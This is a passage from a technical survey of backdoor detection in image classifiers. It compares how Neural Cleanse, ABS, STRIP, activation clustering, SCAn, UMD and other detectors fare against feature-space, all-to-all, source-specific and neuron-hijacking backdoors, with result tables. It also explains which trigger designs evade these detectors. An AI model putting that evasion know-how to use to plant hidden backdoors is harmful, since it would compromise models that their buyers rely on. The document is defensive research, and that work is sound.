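Fu and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each combination of trigger, dataset and label rule. Someone buying a model does not know the trigger and has to use one threshold for every case. When Fu and colleagues pooled all their models, including those with source-specific backdoors, FreeEagle caught 65% of the backdoored models at a false positive rate of 4%. At a false positive rate of 5%, Neural Cleanse caught 28%, ABS 21% and STRIP 14%.

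FreeEagle took between 18 seconds and 18 minutes per model, while Neural Cleanse took ten hours on GTSRB. FreeEagle works less well when the attacker trained the model without data augmentation, or when there are few classes, because it then has fewer averages to compare.

### Inverting triggers outside pixel space

Three newer methods keep the idea of trigger inversion but drop the assumption that the trigger is a fixed set of pixels.

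FeatureRE (2022) builds on the observation that the activations responsible for a backdoor point in a different direction from the rest. It searches for a change to the input that makes the activations of the triggered pictures share such a direction. Like ABS, it judges a model by how often the inverted trigger works.

UNICORN (2023) applies the mask and pattern after converting the picture into another form:

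x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t)

Here φ is a reversible transformation that UNICORN learns during the search, and φ⁻¹ turns the result back into a picture. If φ leaves the picture unchanged, the formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's. A trigger that no fixed mask can describe in pixels may be simple to describe in frequencies or internal features. Reese and colleagues report that UNICORN's inverted triggers worked on an average of 95.6% of pictures across eight attacks. This is not a detection rate, because inversion can also find working triggers in clean models.

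BTI-DBF (2024) first separates a network's features into those that support correct answers and those that do not. It then trains a generator to alter images so that the first set of features stays the same and the second changes as much as possible. This avoids a separate search for every label.

Xu and colleagues found a flaw in that separation. BTI-DBF can classify any number of features as supporting correct answers, so it may put almost all of them in that set and leave none for the backdoor. In tests on 20 ResNet18 models per attack, the original method detected 19 with IAD and all 20 with Bpp, but only 7 with WaNet, 5 with a patch and none with a blend. Adding a penalty on the size of the set raised detections to 18 for WaNet, 18 for the patch and 20 for the blend. *REFINE* (2025) also reports that BTI-DBF reconstructed a patch well, but that its reconstruction of a blending trigger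 looked very different from the real one.

The next table totals Xu and colleagues' results for three architectures on CIFAR-10, with 60 models in each column. It uses the corrected version of BTI-DBF. BAN, which is Xu and colleagues' own method, changes a model's weights to increase its errors and checks whether the errors concentrate in one label.

| Detector | Clean models flagged | Patch | WaNet | IAD | Bpp |
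|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 56 | 34 | 0 | 9 |
| TABOR | 0 | 56 | 27 | 0 | 11 |
| FeatureRE | 10 | 46 | 47 | 37 | 33 |
| UNICORN | 20 | 49 | 55 | 44 | 40 |
| BTI-DBF, corrected | 9 | 53 | 48 | 54 | 50 |
| BAN | 0 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 58 |

Neural Cleanse found more than half of the WaNet backdoors, so a fixed pattern can often trigger a backdoor that was trained with a warp. It found none of the IAD backdoors, probably because the IAD pattern for one picture has little effect on another, which leaves no common pattern for the search to find.

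FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF caught many more feature-space backdoors, but they did worse than Neural Cleanse on plain patches. They also raised false alarms, and UNICORN flagged a third of the clean models. Xu and colleagues think these methods depend too heavily on the distinct internal features that WaNet, IAD and Bpp produce but patches do not. Replacing Neural Cleanse with one of them may therefore catch more warping backdoors but miss more patches.

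### Results at low poisoning rates and on mixed attacks

Detectors performed worse when attackers poisoned less of the training data. Yang and colleagues trained each backdoored model at about the lowest poisoning rate that still kept the attack working well, which was 5% for WaNet and IAD and 1% for Bpp. They scanned ten models of each kind five times and counted a detection only if the method also named the right target label. The table gives percentages of scans. For BTI-DBF, it uses the stricter of two thresholds that they added, because the published version flagged every clean CIFAR-10 model.

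| Detector | Dataset | Clean models flagged | WaNet | IAD | Bpp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | CIFAR-10 | 28% | 26% | 44% | 0% |
| Neural Cleanse | GTSRB | 38% | 72% | 10% | 100% |
| UNICORN | CIFAR-10 | 48% | 56% | 34% | 40% |
| UNICORN | GTSRB | 54% | 82% | 42% | 46% |
| BTI-DBF | CIFAR-10 | 60% | 20% | 32% | 0% |
| BTI-DBF | GTSRB | 100% | 36% | 12% | 0% |

UNICORN and BTI-DBF flagged about half or more of the clean models, so an alarm from either was weak evidence of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse detected the Bpp attack in every scan on GTSRB but in none on CIFAR-10.

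MM-BD, which needs no clean images, did better on some triggers. For each label, it searches for an input that maximizes the margin between that label's score and the next highest, then flags any label whose maximum margin is unusually large. On CIFAR-10, it detected WaNet in 90% of scans, IAD in 76% and Bpp in none, and it raised false alarms in 14% of scans of clean models.

All these approaches did poorly in a larger test, even with 10% of the training data poisoned. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports scans of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. Six of the ten main attacks used feature-space triggers, including WaNet, IAD and Bpp. FreeEagle caught 38% of the backdoored models and flagged 12% of the clean ones. FeatureRE caught 44% and flagged 13%, and MM-BD caught 39% and flagged 21%. For Neural Cleanse, the paper lists a total of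 45% caught, but its results for the separate datasets add up to 58%, with 14% of clean models flagged.

These totals combine patches, blends and feature-space triggers, so they do not show how each detector did on feature-space triggers alone. They also conflict with the original results for FreeEagle, which Fu and colleagues found improved as the number of classes grew. Here FreeEagle did worst on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, catching 24%. *DeBackdoor* (2025) proposes a scanner for defenders who cannot see inside the model, and reports better results than FreeEagle, ABS, Neural Cleanse and STRIP in most of its settings.

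Yu and colleagues' own scanner, DFBScanner, caught 97% of the backdoored models and flagged 1% of the clean ones, taking about a thousandth of a second per model. It examines only the weights and biases of the last layer, looking for a class whose values differ unusually from those of the other classes. Yu and colleagues chose its measurements and thresholds using another 160 clean and 864 backdoored models, and a buyer would need a similar collection for their model's architecture. The benchmark did not include DFST, and the failure of Universal Litmus Patterns is a reason to test DFBScanner on unfamiliar triggers before relying on it.

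### What to expect from each of the six detectors

| Detector | Verdict on feature-space triggers |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Unreliable. It finds some warps by way of a substitute pattern, but missed most filters, most composites and all nine DFST models. |
| ABS | Useful if the model has learned a simple colour change. It caught 21% to 73% of filter backdoors in Fu and colleagues' tests and no finished DFST model. |
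| EX-RAY | Worth adding to ABS for warps, input-dependent patterns and composites, where the pair was right about 82% to 88% of models. It cannot help if ABS finds no trigger. |
| STRIP | Poor on filters and composites, and no better than guessing on triggers computed separately for each image. |
| Activation clustering | Promising for a defender who has the training data, because warps and learned styles separate well inside the network. This is an inference from silhouette scores, and scattered subgroups of poison could defeat a two-way split. |
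| Spectral signatures | Promising for the same reason, but in the rotation test it left enough poison for the backdoor to survive retraining. |

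## All-to-all and source-specific backdoors: which detectors fail and why

A small patch is an easy trigger for most detectors as long as it always leads to the same label. If the label also depends on what the picture shows, several detectors miss even a plain white square. Papers often treat three different cases together:

- One trigger shifts every label, so that a triggered 3 becomes a 4 and a triggered 4 becomes a 5. This is the usual all-to-all backdoor.
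- Each target label has its own trigger, and each trigger works on pictures from every class.
- One trigger works only on pictures from certain classes, which makes the backdoor source-specific.

### What Neural Cleanse's search would find

For each label, Neural Cleanse looks for one small pattern that makes the model assign that label to more than 99% of clean pictures. The table shows how close the attacker's own trigger comes to meeting that requirement in a model with ten equally common classes, counting only pictures from the nine classes other than the target.

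| Label rule | Share of pictures the trigger sends to a target label | Labels with a small pattern to find |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | 100% | One |
| One trigger, label shift | 11% for each of the ten labels | None |
| A different trigger for each label | 100% for each label's own trigger | Every infected label |
| One trigger, one source class | 11% for the target label | None |

Under a label shift, the trigger that turns 3s into 4s also turns 7s into 8s, so it barely helps Neural Cleanse find a pattern that turns every digit into a 4. That pattern also has to override the other classes, so it must be about as large as in a clean model. Suppose the patterns found for the ten classes have norms of 82, 85, 88, 90, 92, 94, 95, 98, 101 and 104. The median is 93 and the MAD is 5. The smallest norm has an anomaly index of 11 / (1.4826 × 5), or about 1.5, so Neural Cleanse does not flag the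 model.

A better search alone would not fix this. If it found a much smaller pattern for every label and each norm fell by 70, to between 12 and 34, the median would also fall by 70. The distances from the median would stay the same, so the highest index would still be about 1.5.

When each infected label has its own trigger, the search for each trigger can succeed, and the outlier test fails only if too many labels have triggers with small norms. On MNIST, the limit was three infected labels out of ten.

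A source-specific trigger also fails the 99% requirement. The target label may still get an unusually small norm, depending on how well the trigger works outside its source classes, which varies widely between models.

### Why STRIP's entropy stays high

Suppose STRIP blends a triggered 3 with a 7, and both digits are equally visible. In an all-to-one model, the trigger determines the label, so the entropy is close to zero. In a label-shift model, the trigger changes 3 to 4 and 7 to 8. If the model gives 4 and 8 a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit. A clean 3 blended with the same 7 would split the prediction between 3 and 7, which also gives 1 bit. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which labels they belong to, so shifting every label by one leaves it unchanged.

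Triggered pictures can even have higher entropy than clean ones, and STRIP misses these because it flags only low entropy. If blending makes the trigger hard to recognise, the model may split its prediction among classes 3, 4, 7 and 8, for an entropy of up to 2 bits.

Giving each label its own trigger does not cause this problem, because each trigger still forces one label whatever the picture shows. Gao and colleagues' test with ten triggers for ten labels supports this.

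ABS should have trouble with label shifts for a similar reason. A neuron that responds to the trigger raises a different label's score for each source class, so its measured effect on any one label may be close to zero.

### Nine attacks and five defences

Veldanda and Garg compared five defences on nine backdoored models. They had tuned the training settings to make each attack as effective as possible. Besides Neural Cleanse, STRIP and ABS, they tested fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean pictures rarely activate, and a method by Qiao and colleagues that reconstructs a distribution of possible triggers.

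The table gives attack success rates before and after each repair, and the share of triggered pictures that STRIP missed at a false rejection rate of 3%. An asterisk marks models for which Neural Cleanse was given the target label, so those figures reflect only how well its repair step works. The last two rows list results for lipstick, coloured eyebrows and sunglasses, in that order.

| Trigger and label rule | Dataset | No defence | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | Missed by STRIP |
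|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned patch, all-to-all | MNIST | 95.9% | 57.4% | Failed | 99.2% |
| Fixed noise, correct labels in training | MNIST | 100% | 14.7% | 4.8%* | 43.5% |
| Two patches that must appear together | CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8%* | 22.2% |
| Post-it note | GTSRB | 99.8% | 99.7% | 12.4% | 100% |
| Gotham filter | GTSRB | 90.1% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 99.95% |
| Sunglasses | YouTube Face | 99.98% | 96.0% | 38.1%* | 10.3% |
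| Lipstick | YouTube Face | 91.5% | 90.5% | 28.4%* | 18.4% |
| Three triggers, one label | YouTube Face | 92%, 92%, 100% | 45%, 65%, 95% | 0%, 0%, 9%* | 12%, 64%, 6% |
| Three triggers, three labels | YouTube Face | 92%, 91%, 100% | 52%, 82%, 0% | 31%, 0%, 96%* | 16%, 54%, 16% |

No defence worked against the all-to-all backdoor. Neural Cleanse failed, Qiao and colleagues' method did not finish in time, and after fine-pruning the attack still worked on more than half of the triggered pictures. Veldanda and Garg could not run ABS on this model.

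STRIP's 99.2% miss rate is slightly worse than chance, since rejecting 3% of pictures at random would miss 97% of the triggered ones. This fits the idea that triggered pictures can score higher than clean ones. At the same false rejection rate, STRIP missed only 0.75% in Gao and colleagues' all-to-one digit test, though that test used a different model.

The label rule does not explain all of STRIP's failures, since STRIP did just as badly on the Post-it note and the filter, which each had a single target label. A high miss rate in one all-to-all model is therefore weaker evidence about the label rule than it appears, and much of the support for that explanation comes from the entropy argument.

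The models in the last two rows have the same three triggers, which share a label in one model and have separate labels in the other. STRIP's miss rates are fairly similar for both, as expected if separate triggers don't violate its assumptions. Neural Cleanse's repair removed the eyebrow trigger from both models, but the sunglasses trigger still worked in the model with three labels.

### From one target label to ten

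In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained CIFAR-10 models with the same trigger, a 3 × 3 white square, and a poisoning rate of 5%, but divided the classes among 1, 2, 5, 8 or 10 target labels. With one target label, each of six defences cut attack success from 97.4% to about 12% or less, but none worked reliably with two or more.

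With one target label, Neural Cleanse found that label's norm to be clearly the smallest. With two or more, the norms were all similar, so no label stood out. IBD-PSC weakened more gradually. Wang, Tian and colleagues used it to pick out suspicious training samples, then retrained the model to forget them. The attack still succeeded 5.9% of the time with two target labels, 43.0% with five, 51.6% with eight and 72.5% with ten. IBD-PSC relies on triggered images keeping their label when it amplifies the model's parameters, which happened only with one target label.

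When each target label had its own version of the patch, IBD-PSC kept attack success below 40% for two, five, eight and ten labels. Its failure therefore has less to do with the number of target labels than with whether the target label depends on the picture's true class.

The defences also struggled with less poison. This table shows the average attack success left after each defence at a poisoning rate of 0.6%.

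| Defence | 2 labels | 5 labels | 8 labels | 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse and repair | 30.3% | 70.4% | 73.8% | 68.1% |
| IBD-PSC and retraining | 17.1% | 60.9% | 57.4% | 63.9% |
| SCALE-UP and retraining | 70.6% | 71.6% | 69.9% | 57.4% |
| Fine-pruning | 55.6% | 70.4% | 63.8% | 44.6% |

Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 75% to 82% of triggered pictures at a slightly lower poisoning rate of 0.5%, so Neural Cleanse achieved little with eight or ten labels. With two labels, the attack success rate after Neural Cleanse averaged 30.3%, but the standard deviation across five runs was 29.9 points. Neural Cleanse removed most of the backdoor in some runs and very little in others.

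This resistance comes with a lower success rate. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the all-to-one attack succeeded on 87.8% of triggered images, while success was below 72% with two target labels, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten. The model has to learn both the trigger and a rule for each class, which takes more examples. A reliable all-to-all backdoor therefore requires more altered images in the training set, and a defender who has the data can look for them.

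### Source-specific triggers often leak

A trigger that the attacker adds only to stop signs in the training data may still work on other signs. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained GTSRB models on data in which 0.5% of the images were poisoned, all from a single source class. The trigger worked on 99.6% of pictures from that class, but it also made the models assign the target label to 54.6% of pictures from all classes. The trigger in the stop-sign model described at the start may also have worked on other signs, since that model's poison came from one class too.

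Leakage helps detectors that look for a pattern with a general effect. Yang and colleagues tested patch-triggered CIFAR-10 backdoors with one source class, one target class and a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Neural Cleanse identified the right target in 94% of scans of ordinary backdoored models, but in only 48% of scans when the backdoor leaked less.

Tang and colleagues tested detectors on backdoors whose triggers rarely worked outside the source class. In one such GTSRB model, the trigger worked on 98.0% of pictures from the source class and 4.7% of the rest. They scanned 1,376 of these models with Neural Cleanse, covering all 43 possible targets and 32 triggers. It flagged 6.5% of the target labels and 5.4% of the uninfected ones, so target labels were barely more likely to be flagged.

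Neural Cleanse still raised 3,185 flags, more than two per model on average, but 97% of them were for the wrong label. It could have looked effective in an evaluation that counted any flag on a backdoored model as a detection.

The next table gives each detector's false positive rate when it is set to catch 95% of its targets. Here, Neural Cleanse, activation clustering and SCAn flag labels, whereas STRIP flags images and ABS flags models.

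| Detector | GTSRB, all-to-one | GTSRB, source-specific | CIFAR-10, all-to-one | CIFAR-10, source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| STRIP | 1.8% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| ABS | Not tested | Not tested | Not reported | 64.3% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |

Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing on source-specific backdoors. Fu and colleagues similarly found that Neural Cleanse caught at most 23% of source-specific patch backdoors, while FreeEagle caught 71% to 89%.

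STRIP did better on CIFAR-10 than on GTSRB, probably because CIFAR-10 has fewer classes. If STRIP draws 100 overlays evenly from all classes, about ten come from the source class on CIFAR-10 but only two or three on GTSRB. The trigger is most likely to keep working on those overlays. Tang and colleagues tried using overlays only from the source class, which a real defender would not know. STRIP's false positive rate fell to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 but was still 54.2% on GTSRB.

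### Screening the training data label by label

Activation clustering and spectral signatures examine one label at a time, so they don't need a single target label to stand out from the others. Activation clustering succeeded in its own label-shift test, with 10% of every class poisoned. But an all-to-all attack spreads its poisoned samples across all classes, which leaves few in each and makes them harder to detect.

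An attack that alters 0.5% of CIFAR-10 changes 250 images. If the attacker gives them all one label, they make up about 4.8% of that class. Under a label shift, each class of 5,000 images contains only 25 of them, or 0.5%. For Tran and colleagues' proof for spectral signatures to apply, the means of the clean and poisoned images would then have to be about 35σ apart, compared with 11σ at 5%. K-means would probably split the clean images and leave the 25 poisoned ones among them. Wang, Tian and colleagues found that a ten-label attack at this rate still succeeded on 75.9% of triggered images.

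Spectral signatures has one advantage here because it removes images from every class. With an allowance of 250 poisoned images, it removes the 375 highest-scoring images per class. A label shift puts 25 poisoned images in each class, so the method would remove them all if they scored in the top 7.5%. This result is calculated, not tested, and the method would miss the poison if it followed none of the directions in which the class varies most.

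Source-specific backdoors are hard to detect for a different reason. The network's representations of poisoned images may overlap with those of clean ones. Tang and colleagues plotted the representations for a target class along their two main directions of variation. Poisoned and clean images were separate for an all-to-one backdoor but mixed for a source-specific one. They argue that spectral signatures must fail for the same reason as activation clustering, but they report no figures for spectral signatures.

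### SCAn compares one group with two

Tang and colleagues' own method, SCAn, judges each class using information from all the others. It assumes that an image's representation is the sum of two parts:

representation = identity of the class + variation

SCAn assumes that variation in pose, lighting and the like has the same distribution in every class. An infected class then contains two identities, one for its clean images and one for the poisoned images.

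1. Run clean images through the trained model and estimate S, the covariance of the variation.
2. For each class in the training set, assign the images to two groups at random.
3. Estimate the groups' means, μ₁ and μ₂, and project every image on the direction S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂).
4. Reassign each image to the closer group along that direction, and repeat from step 3 until nothing changes.
5. Calculate J = 2 · log(likelihood with two groups / likelihood with one group).
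6. Standardise the J values with the median and MAD, and flag a class whose result exceeds about 7.39.

Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces the influence of directions in which clean images vary a lot, much as whitening does in SPECTRE. Groups that look mixed in a plot of the main directions may therefore still be separable. SCAn worked in one test with clean images equal to only 0.3% of the dataset, and in another with up to 17% of the supposedly clean images poisoned.

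Step 6 fails against all-to-all attacks for the same reason as the anomaly index. If every class contains two groups, every J is high and none is an outlier. On CIFAR-10, Aseervatham and colleagues measured an F1 score of 99.6% for SCAn with opaque all-to-one triggers and 0% with all-to-all ones. In the all-to-all test, the Variance-Based Defense scored 93.6% and AGPD 84.9%. The trigger's position differed for each class, so this test combined a label shift with separate triggers.

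Tang and colleagues acknowledge that SCAn works only if fewer than half the classes are infected. In their tests with separate triggers on GTSRB, it began to miss infected classes at eight triggers when it had a set of clean images 1% the size of the training set. With 18%, it could handle infections in 21 of the 43 classes.

The J values might still be useful against all-to-all attacks if the defender compared them with values from a trusted dataset instead of with one another. Aseervatham and colleagues' test does not show whether this would work, because they used SCAn's default settings.

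### Scanning every pair of classes

A model scanner can avoid the 99% problem by searching for a trigger separately for each pair of source and target classes. A model with K classes has K(K − 1) such pairs, which is 90 for 10 classes and 999,000 for 1,000, so a full scan quickly becomes too slow as K grows.

False alarms are also a problem. With 90 independent, normally distributed norms and an alarm level of 2, a clean model would have about an 87% chance of at least one flag. Natural triggers between similar classes cause more false alarms. In *UMD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) ran a simple outlier test on the class pairs of ten clean CIFAR-10 models, and it flagged all ten.

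UMD checks whether a trigger found for one pair of source and target classes also works on other pairs. In a CIFAR-10 model with a backdoor that shifts each label to the next class, the pattern that makes the model classify cats as deer should also make it classify horses as ships. A natural trigger that makes it classify cats as dogs should have no similar effect on horses.

1. Invert a trigger for every pair of classes.
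2. For every two pairs, measure how often the trigger from one also produces the target label of the other.
3. Select a set of pairs whose triggers work on one another but not on pairs outside the set. Each source class may appear only once.
4. Compare the sizes of the selected triggers with those of the rest.

The score in the last step is

(median of 1/size in the set − median of 1/size outside it) / (1.4826 × MAD outside it)

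UMD leaves the selected pairs out of the MAD, which keeps many infected pairs from masking one another. It also raises its detection threshold as the number of pairs grows. With ten classes and ten pairs in the set, the threshold is about 3.2.

Xiang and colleagues tested all-to-all backdoors with a random target for each class. The trigger was either a patch or a faint pattern added to the image. The table gives the share of backdoored models detected.

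| Detector | CIFAR-10, all-to-one | CIFAR-10, all-to-all | GTSRB, all-to-one | GTSRB, all-to-all | Imagenette, all-to-one | Imagenette, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 55% | 30% | 85% | 35% | 85% | 15% |
| ABS | 90% | 20% | 35% | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| K-Arm | 100% | 45% | 100% | 75% | 90% | 80% |
| UMD | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Neural Cleanse flagged 40% of clean CIFAR-10 models but only 30% of all-to-all ones, so a flag there was not evidence of an all-to-all backdoor. UMD flagged 10% of clean models on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and 20% on Imagenette. Xiang and colleagues gave ABS and K-Arm an advantage by choosing their thresholds using models known to be clean or backdoored.

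ABS reaches 70% on Imagenette despite poor results elsewhere. The Imagenette column covers only ten models with the faint pattern, because the patch attack mostly failed there.

UMD also handled separate triggers once Xiang and colleagues let it select several sets of pairs. It identified 28 of 30 triggers in ten models with three triggers each. It also detected 80% of models whose backdoor had a single source and target. Because UMD always selects at least two pairs, it depends on leakage to supply the second pair in these models, so a backdoor that leaks very little could be harder to find.

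EX-RAY was not part of this comparison, but it addresses the same false alarms. It works with a victim class and a target class, so it could check the triggers that a pairwise scan finds. The results on TrojAI's second round, where some backdoors attacked only one or two classes, suggest this could work for source-specific backdoors.

### Suppressing a class's own features

Comparing labels can mislead because a clean label with very distinctive features can produce an extreme result, while a weak trigger may produce an ordinary one. Yang and colleagues still compare labels, but their class subspace orthogonalization discourages the search from using the features that normally identify the label. The search then has little left to use for a clean label, but it can still use the trigger's contribution for the attacker's target.

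The method uses ten clean pictures per class to learn which internal features identify each class. It then adds a penalty to an existing detector's search:

new loss = original loss + λ · average similarity to the label's own features

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of features, with negative values set to zero. Yang and colleagues added the penalty to several detectors, including Neural Cleanse and MM-BD. The table shows their GTSRB results averaged over four triggers: a patch, a chessboard pattern, a single pixel and a blend. In the seven-to-one backdoors, the trigger works on seven source classes.

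| Detector | Clean models flagged | All-to-one | Seven-to-one | Seven-to-one, less leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 38% | 72.0% | 58.5% | 41.0% |
| Neural Cleanse with penalty | 26% | 88.5% | 77.5% | 51.5% |
| MM-BD | 24% | 50.0% | 53.0% | 39.0% |
| MM-BD with penalty | 14% | 81.0% | 92.0% | 65.5% |

The penalty improved detection in every column and reduced false alarms. The all-to-one and seven-to-one columns are not directly comparable, because the seven-to-one models had poisoning rates of 3.2% to 8.1%, compared with 0.1% to 1.1% for the all-to-one models. The models in the last two columns had the same rates of mislabelled poison, so the drop between those columns shows how much these detectors rely on leakage.

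On a 40-class subset of TinyImageNet, Neural Cleanse flagged 90% of clean models without the penalty and 72% with it. An alarm on this subset is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, even though the method identified the right target in every scan of a seven-to-one patch backdoor.

Class subspace orthogonalization probably does not solve the all-to-all problem. Under a label shift, the trigger contributes to every label, so removing ordinary features should leave ten similar results and no outlier.

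### Verdict on each detector

| Detector | One trigger, label shift | A different trigger for each label | One trigger, some classes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Unreliable. The norms have no outlier, and on CIFAR-10 it flagged clean models more often. | Works while few labels are infected. | Works on some triggers that leak, and close to guessing on those that don't. |
| ABS | Caught 10% to 20% of models on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but 70% in a small test on Imagenette. | Probably suitable, since each label has one trigger that works on every class. | Poor, with a 64% false positive rate when set to catch 95% of backdoored models. |
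| EX-RAY | Could help a pairwise scan, but this is an inference. | Depends on which triggers the first scanner finds. | Suitable in principle, because it compares a victim class with a target class. |
| STRIP | Fails. It missed 99.2% of triggered pictures. | Works about as well as with a single label. | Poor, and worse when there are many classes. |
| Activation clustering | Worked with 10% of each class poisoned. Likely to miss much smaller shares. | Depends on the share of poison in each class. | Weak on triggers that leak little, especially on GTSRB. |
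| Spectral signatures | A generous removal quota could catch thinly spread poison, but this is an inference. | Depends on the share of poison in each class. | Likely to fail when poisoned and clean images mix inside the network. |

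## Neuron hijacking and direct changes to weights: which detectors fail and why

An attacker who has a finished model can plant a backdoor in it without seeing its training data. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2017) introduced one such attack, neuron hijacking. The attacker creates a trigger that strongly activates a few of the model's internal neurons, then retrains part of the model on synthetic pictures so that this activation leads to the target label. Other attacks skip the retraining and change the weights directly.

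### No poisoned training set to screen

Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for the poisoned samples used to train the backdoor into the model. In a hijacking attack, the attacker makes those samples and has no reason to share them. Searching the original training set would not help, because it is clean.

When activation clustering overlooks scarce poison, a more sensitive method may still find it. With these attacks, the defender has no poisoned training data to inspect, so they have to examine the model or its live inputs instead.

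A team that trains on its own clean data can have the same problem if it starts from a downloaded model, because the starting weights may already contain the backdoor. Gu and colleagues' test with Swedish signs suggests that further training on clean pictures may not remove it.

### Neural Cleanse on hijacked face models

Neural Cleanse detected both of the hijacked face recognition models that the attack's developers shared with Wang and colleagues. One trigger was a square and the other was a watermark made of text and a symbol, and each covered 7% of the image. Scanning all 2,622 labels could have taken up to 17 days, so Wang and colleagues stopped most of the searches early, as they did for YouTube Face.

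The inverted triggers were much smaller than the real ones. The table compares them with those from the four poisoned models. The last column covers the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most to the backdoor.

| Model | Size of inverted trigger, as a share of the real one | Activation it causes, as a share of the real trigger's |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, poisoned | 75% | 89% |
| GTSRB, poisoned | 92% | 89% |
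| YouTube Face, poisoned | 91% | 86% |
| PubFig, poisoned | 30% | 74% |
| Face model, hijacked with a square | 9% | 47% |
| Face model, hijacked with a watermark | 16% | 50% |

In the hijacked models, the inverted triggers also looked different from the real ones and appeared in different places. Wang and colleagues argue that retuning specific neurons inevitably affects others, which lets many patterns besides the chosen trigger activate the backdoor. This helps Neural Cleanse, which looks for the smallest pattern that works. For the square trigger, that pattern had a norm equal to 0.6% of the image's pixels.

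Neural Cleanse did worse in the ABS paper. Liu, Lee and colleagues ran it on hijacked face models, but the scan timed out, so that test was inconclusive. It missed a hijacked age-estimation model in all five runs, even with the full training set. That model had only eight labels, and its trigger covered more than 6% of the image. Neural Cleanse generally tolerates larger triggers when there are more labels, which may explain why it succeeded on face models elsewhere but missed this one.

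### Why pruning left the backdoor in place

Wang and colleagues tried to repair the model with the square trigger by pruning the neurons that responded most to the inverted trigger. After they removed 30% of the neurons, the inverted trigger worked on only 10.1% of pictures, but the real one still worked on 87.3%. The inverted trigger had activated the backdoor's neurons only about half as strongly as the real one, so it was a poor guide to which neurons to remove.

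A defender could easily mistake this for a successful repair, because they can test only with the inverted trigger. The same mismatch weakened the filter for live inputs. At a false positive rate of 5%, the filter missed 4.3% of triggered pictures in one hijacked model and 28.5% in the other. Both rates were higher than in any of the poisoned models.

Retraining with the inverted trigger worked much better, cutting attack success to 3.7% for the square and 0% for the watermark. Retraining on clean pictures alone cut it to 10.9% and 0%, although this had barely affected the models backdoored by data poisoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that hijacking depends on a few finely tuned neurons, which ordinary training soon resets, whereas data poisoning changes every layer.

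The hijacked models were also less accurate on clean pictures, at about 71% compared with 77.2% for the original. Retraining raised accuracy to about 79%. A buyer who knows the original model's accuracy might notice the drop, but a buyer with a trusted copy of the original could use that copy instead.

### ABS on three hijacked models

ABS stimulates neurons one at a time, which suits it to detecting attacks that work through a few chosen neurons. Liu, Lee and colleagues tested it on the age model and two face models, one with a square trigger and one with a watermark. The triggers ABS reconstructed worked on 100% of the test pictures for all three. For the clean versions, the highest success rates were 10% for faces and 38% for age. ABS limited trigger size to 6%, slightly below the 7% that Wang and colleagues report for the face triggers, so it probably found smaller substitutes too.

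The face models had an average of eight compromised neurons and the age model had seven, more than any other group in the study. A trigger inverted from any one of these neurons was enough to detect the backdoor.

In the age model, the share of pictures that changed label separated compromised neurons from other candidates. The change in output alone would not have identified the backdoor, because triggers inverted from compromised neurons raised the model's largest output by 1.7, while those from other candidates raised it by 1.9.

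These results come from only three models, and detecting all three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 37%. All three models came from the attack's developers, and five of the ABS paper's six authors also co-wrote the hijacking paper. An independent test on new hijacked models would be stronger evidence.

### When several neurons must fire together

ABS can fail if the backdoor needs two neurons to be active at once. Suppose a later neuron has the output

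max(0, a + b − 100)

where a and b are the activations of two earlier neurons. Both are 0 on clean pictures, and each responds to a different patch, which raises it to 70. With both patches the output is 40, and with only one it is 0.

ABS holds b at 0 while it varies a, so the output does not rise until a passes 100. The first neuron may still become a candidate, but if no picture can raise it above 70, the search will not find a working trigger. The search also penalises changes in other neurons, which makes it less likely to add the second patch.

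This may explain why ABS missed the finished DFST models and the two-patch trigger that Veldanda and Garg tested. They tried only one model with that trigger and give no score for it, so it is unclear which step failed.

Liu, Lee and colleagues acknowledge the single-neuron assumption and suggest stimulating groups of neurons. This would be difficult because a layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, and ABS would have to try many combinations of activations for each pair. They compared triggers inverted from one neuron and from several, but one neuron was already sufficient in those models, so the comparison does not show whether the extension would find a combined trigger.

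Spreading a backdoor over more neurons can also reduce the model's accuracy. When Liu, Lee and colleagues trained models to evade ABS, accuracy on clean inputs usually fell as individual neurons stood out less. They stopped once accuracy had dropped by more than 3 percentage points, and ABS still detected all of these models.

### STRIP has not had a direct test

STRIP looks only at the model's outputs, so it does not matter how many neurons carry the backdoor. Gao and colleagues tested it on triggers from earlier papers, including the hijacking paper, but planted them by poisoning the training data. STRIP's good results show that it can detect these triggers in a poisoned model, but not that it can detect them in a hijacked one.

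Some indirect evidence suggests that it would. In Wang and colleagues' hijacked models, the inverted triggers caused only about half the usual activation but still worked on more than 97.5% of pictures, so a real trigger weakened by blending might still force its label. When Gao and colleagues planted one of their triggers at opacities from 10% to 50%, STRIP missed at most 0.1% of the triggered pictures at a false rejection rate of 0.5%.

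### Backdoors written directly into the weights

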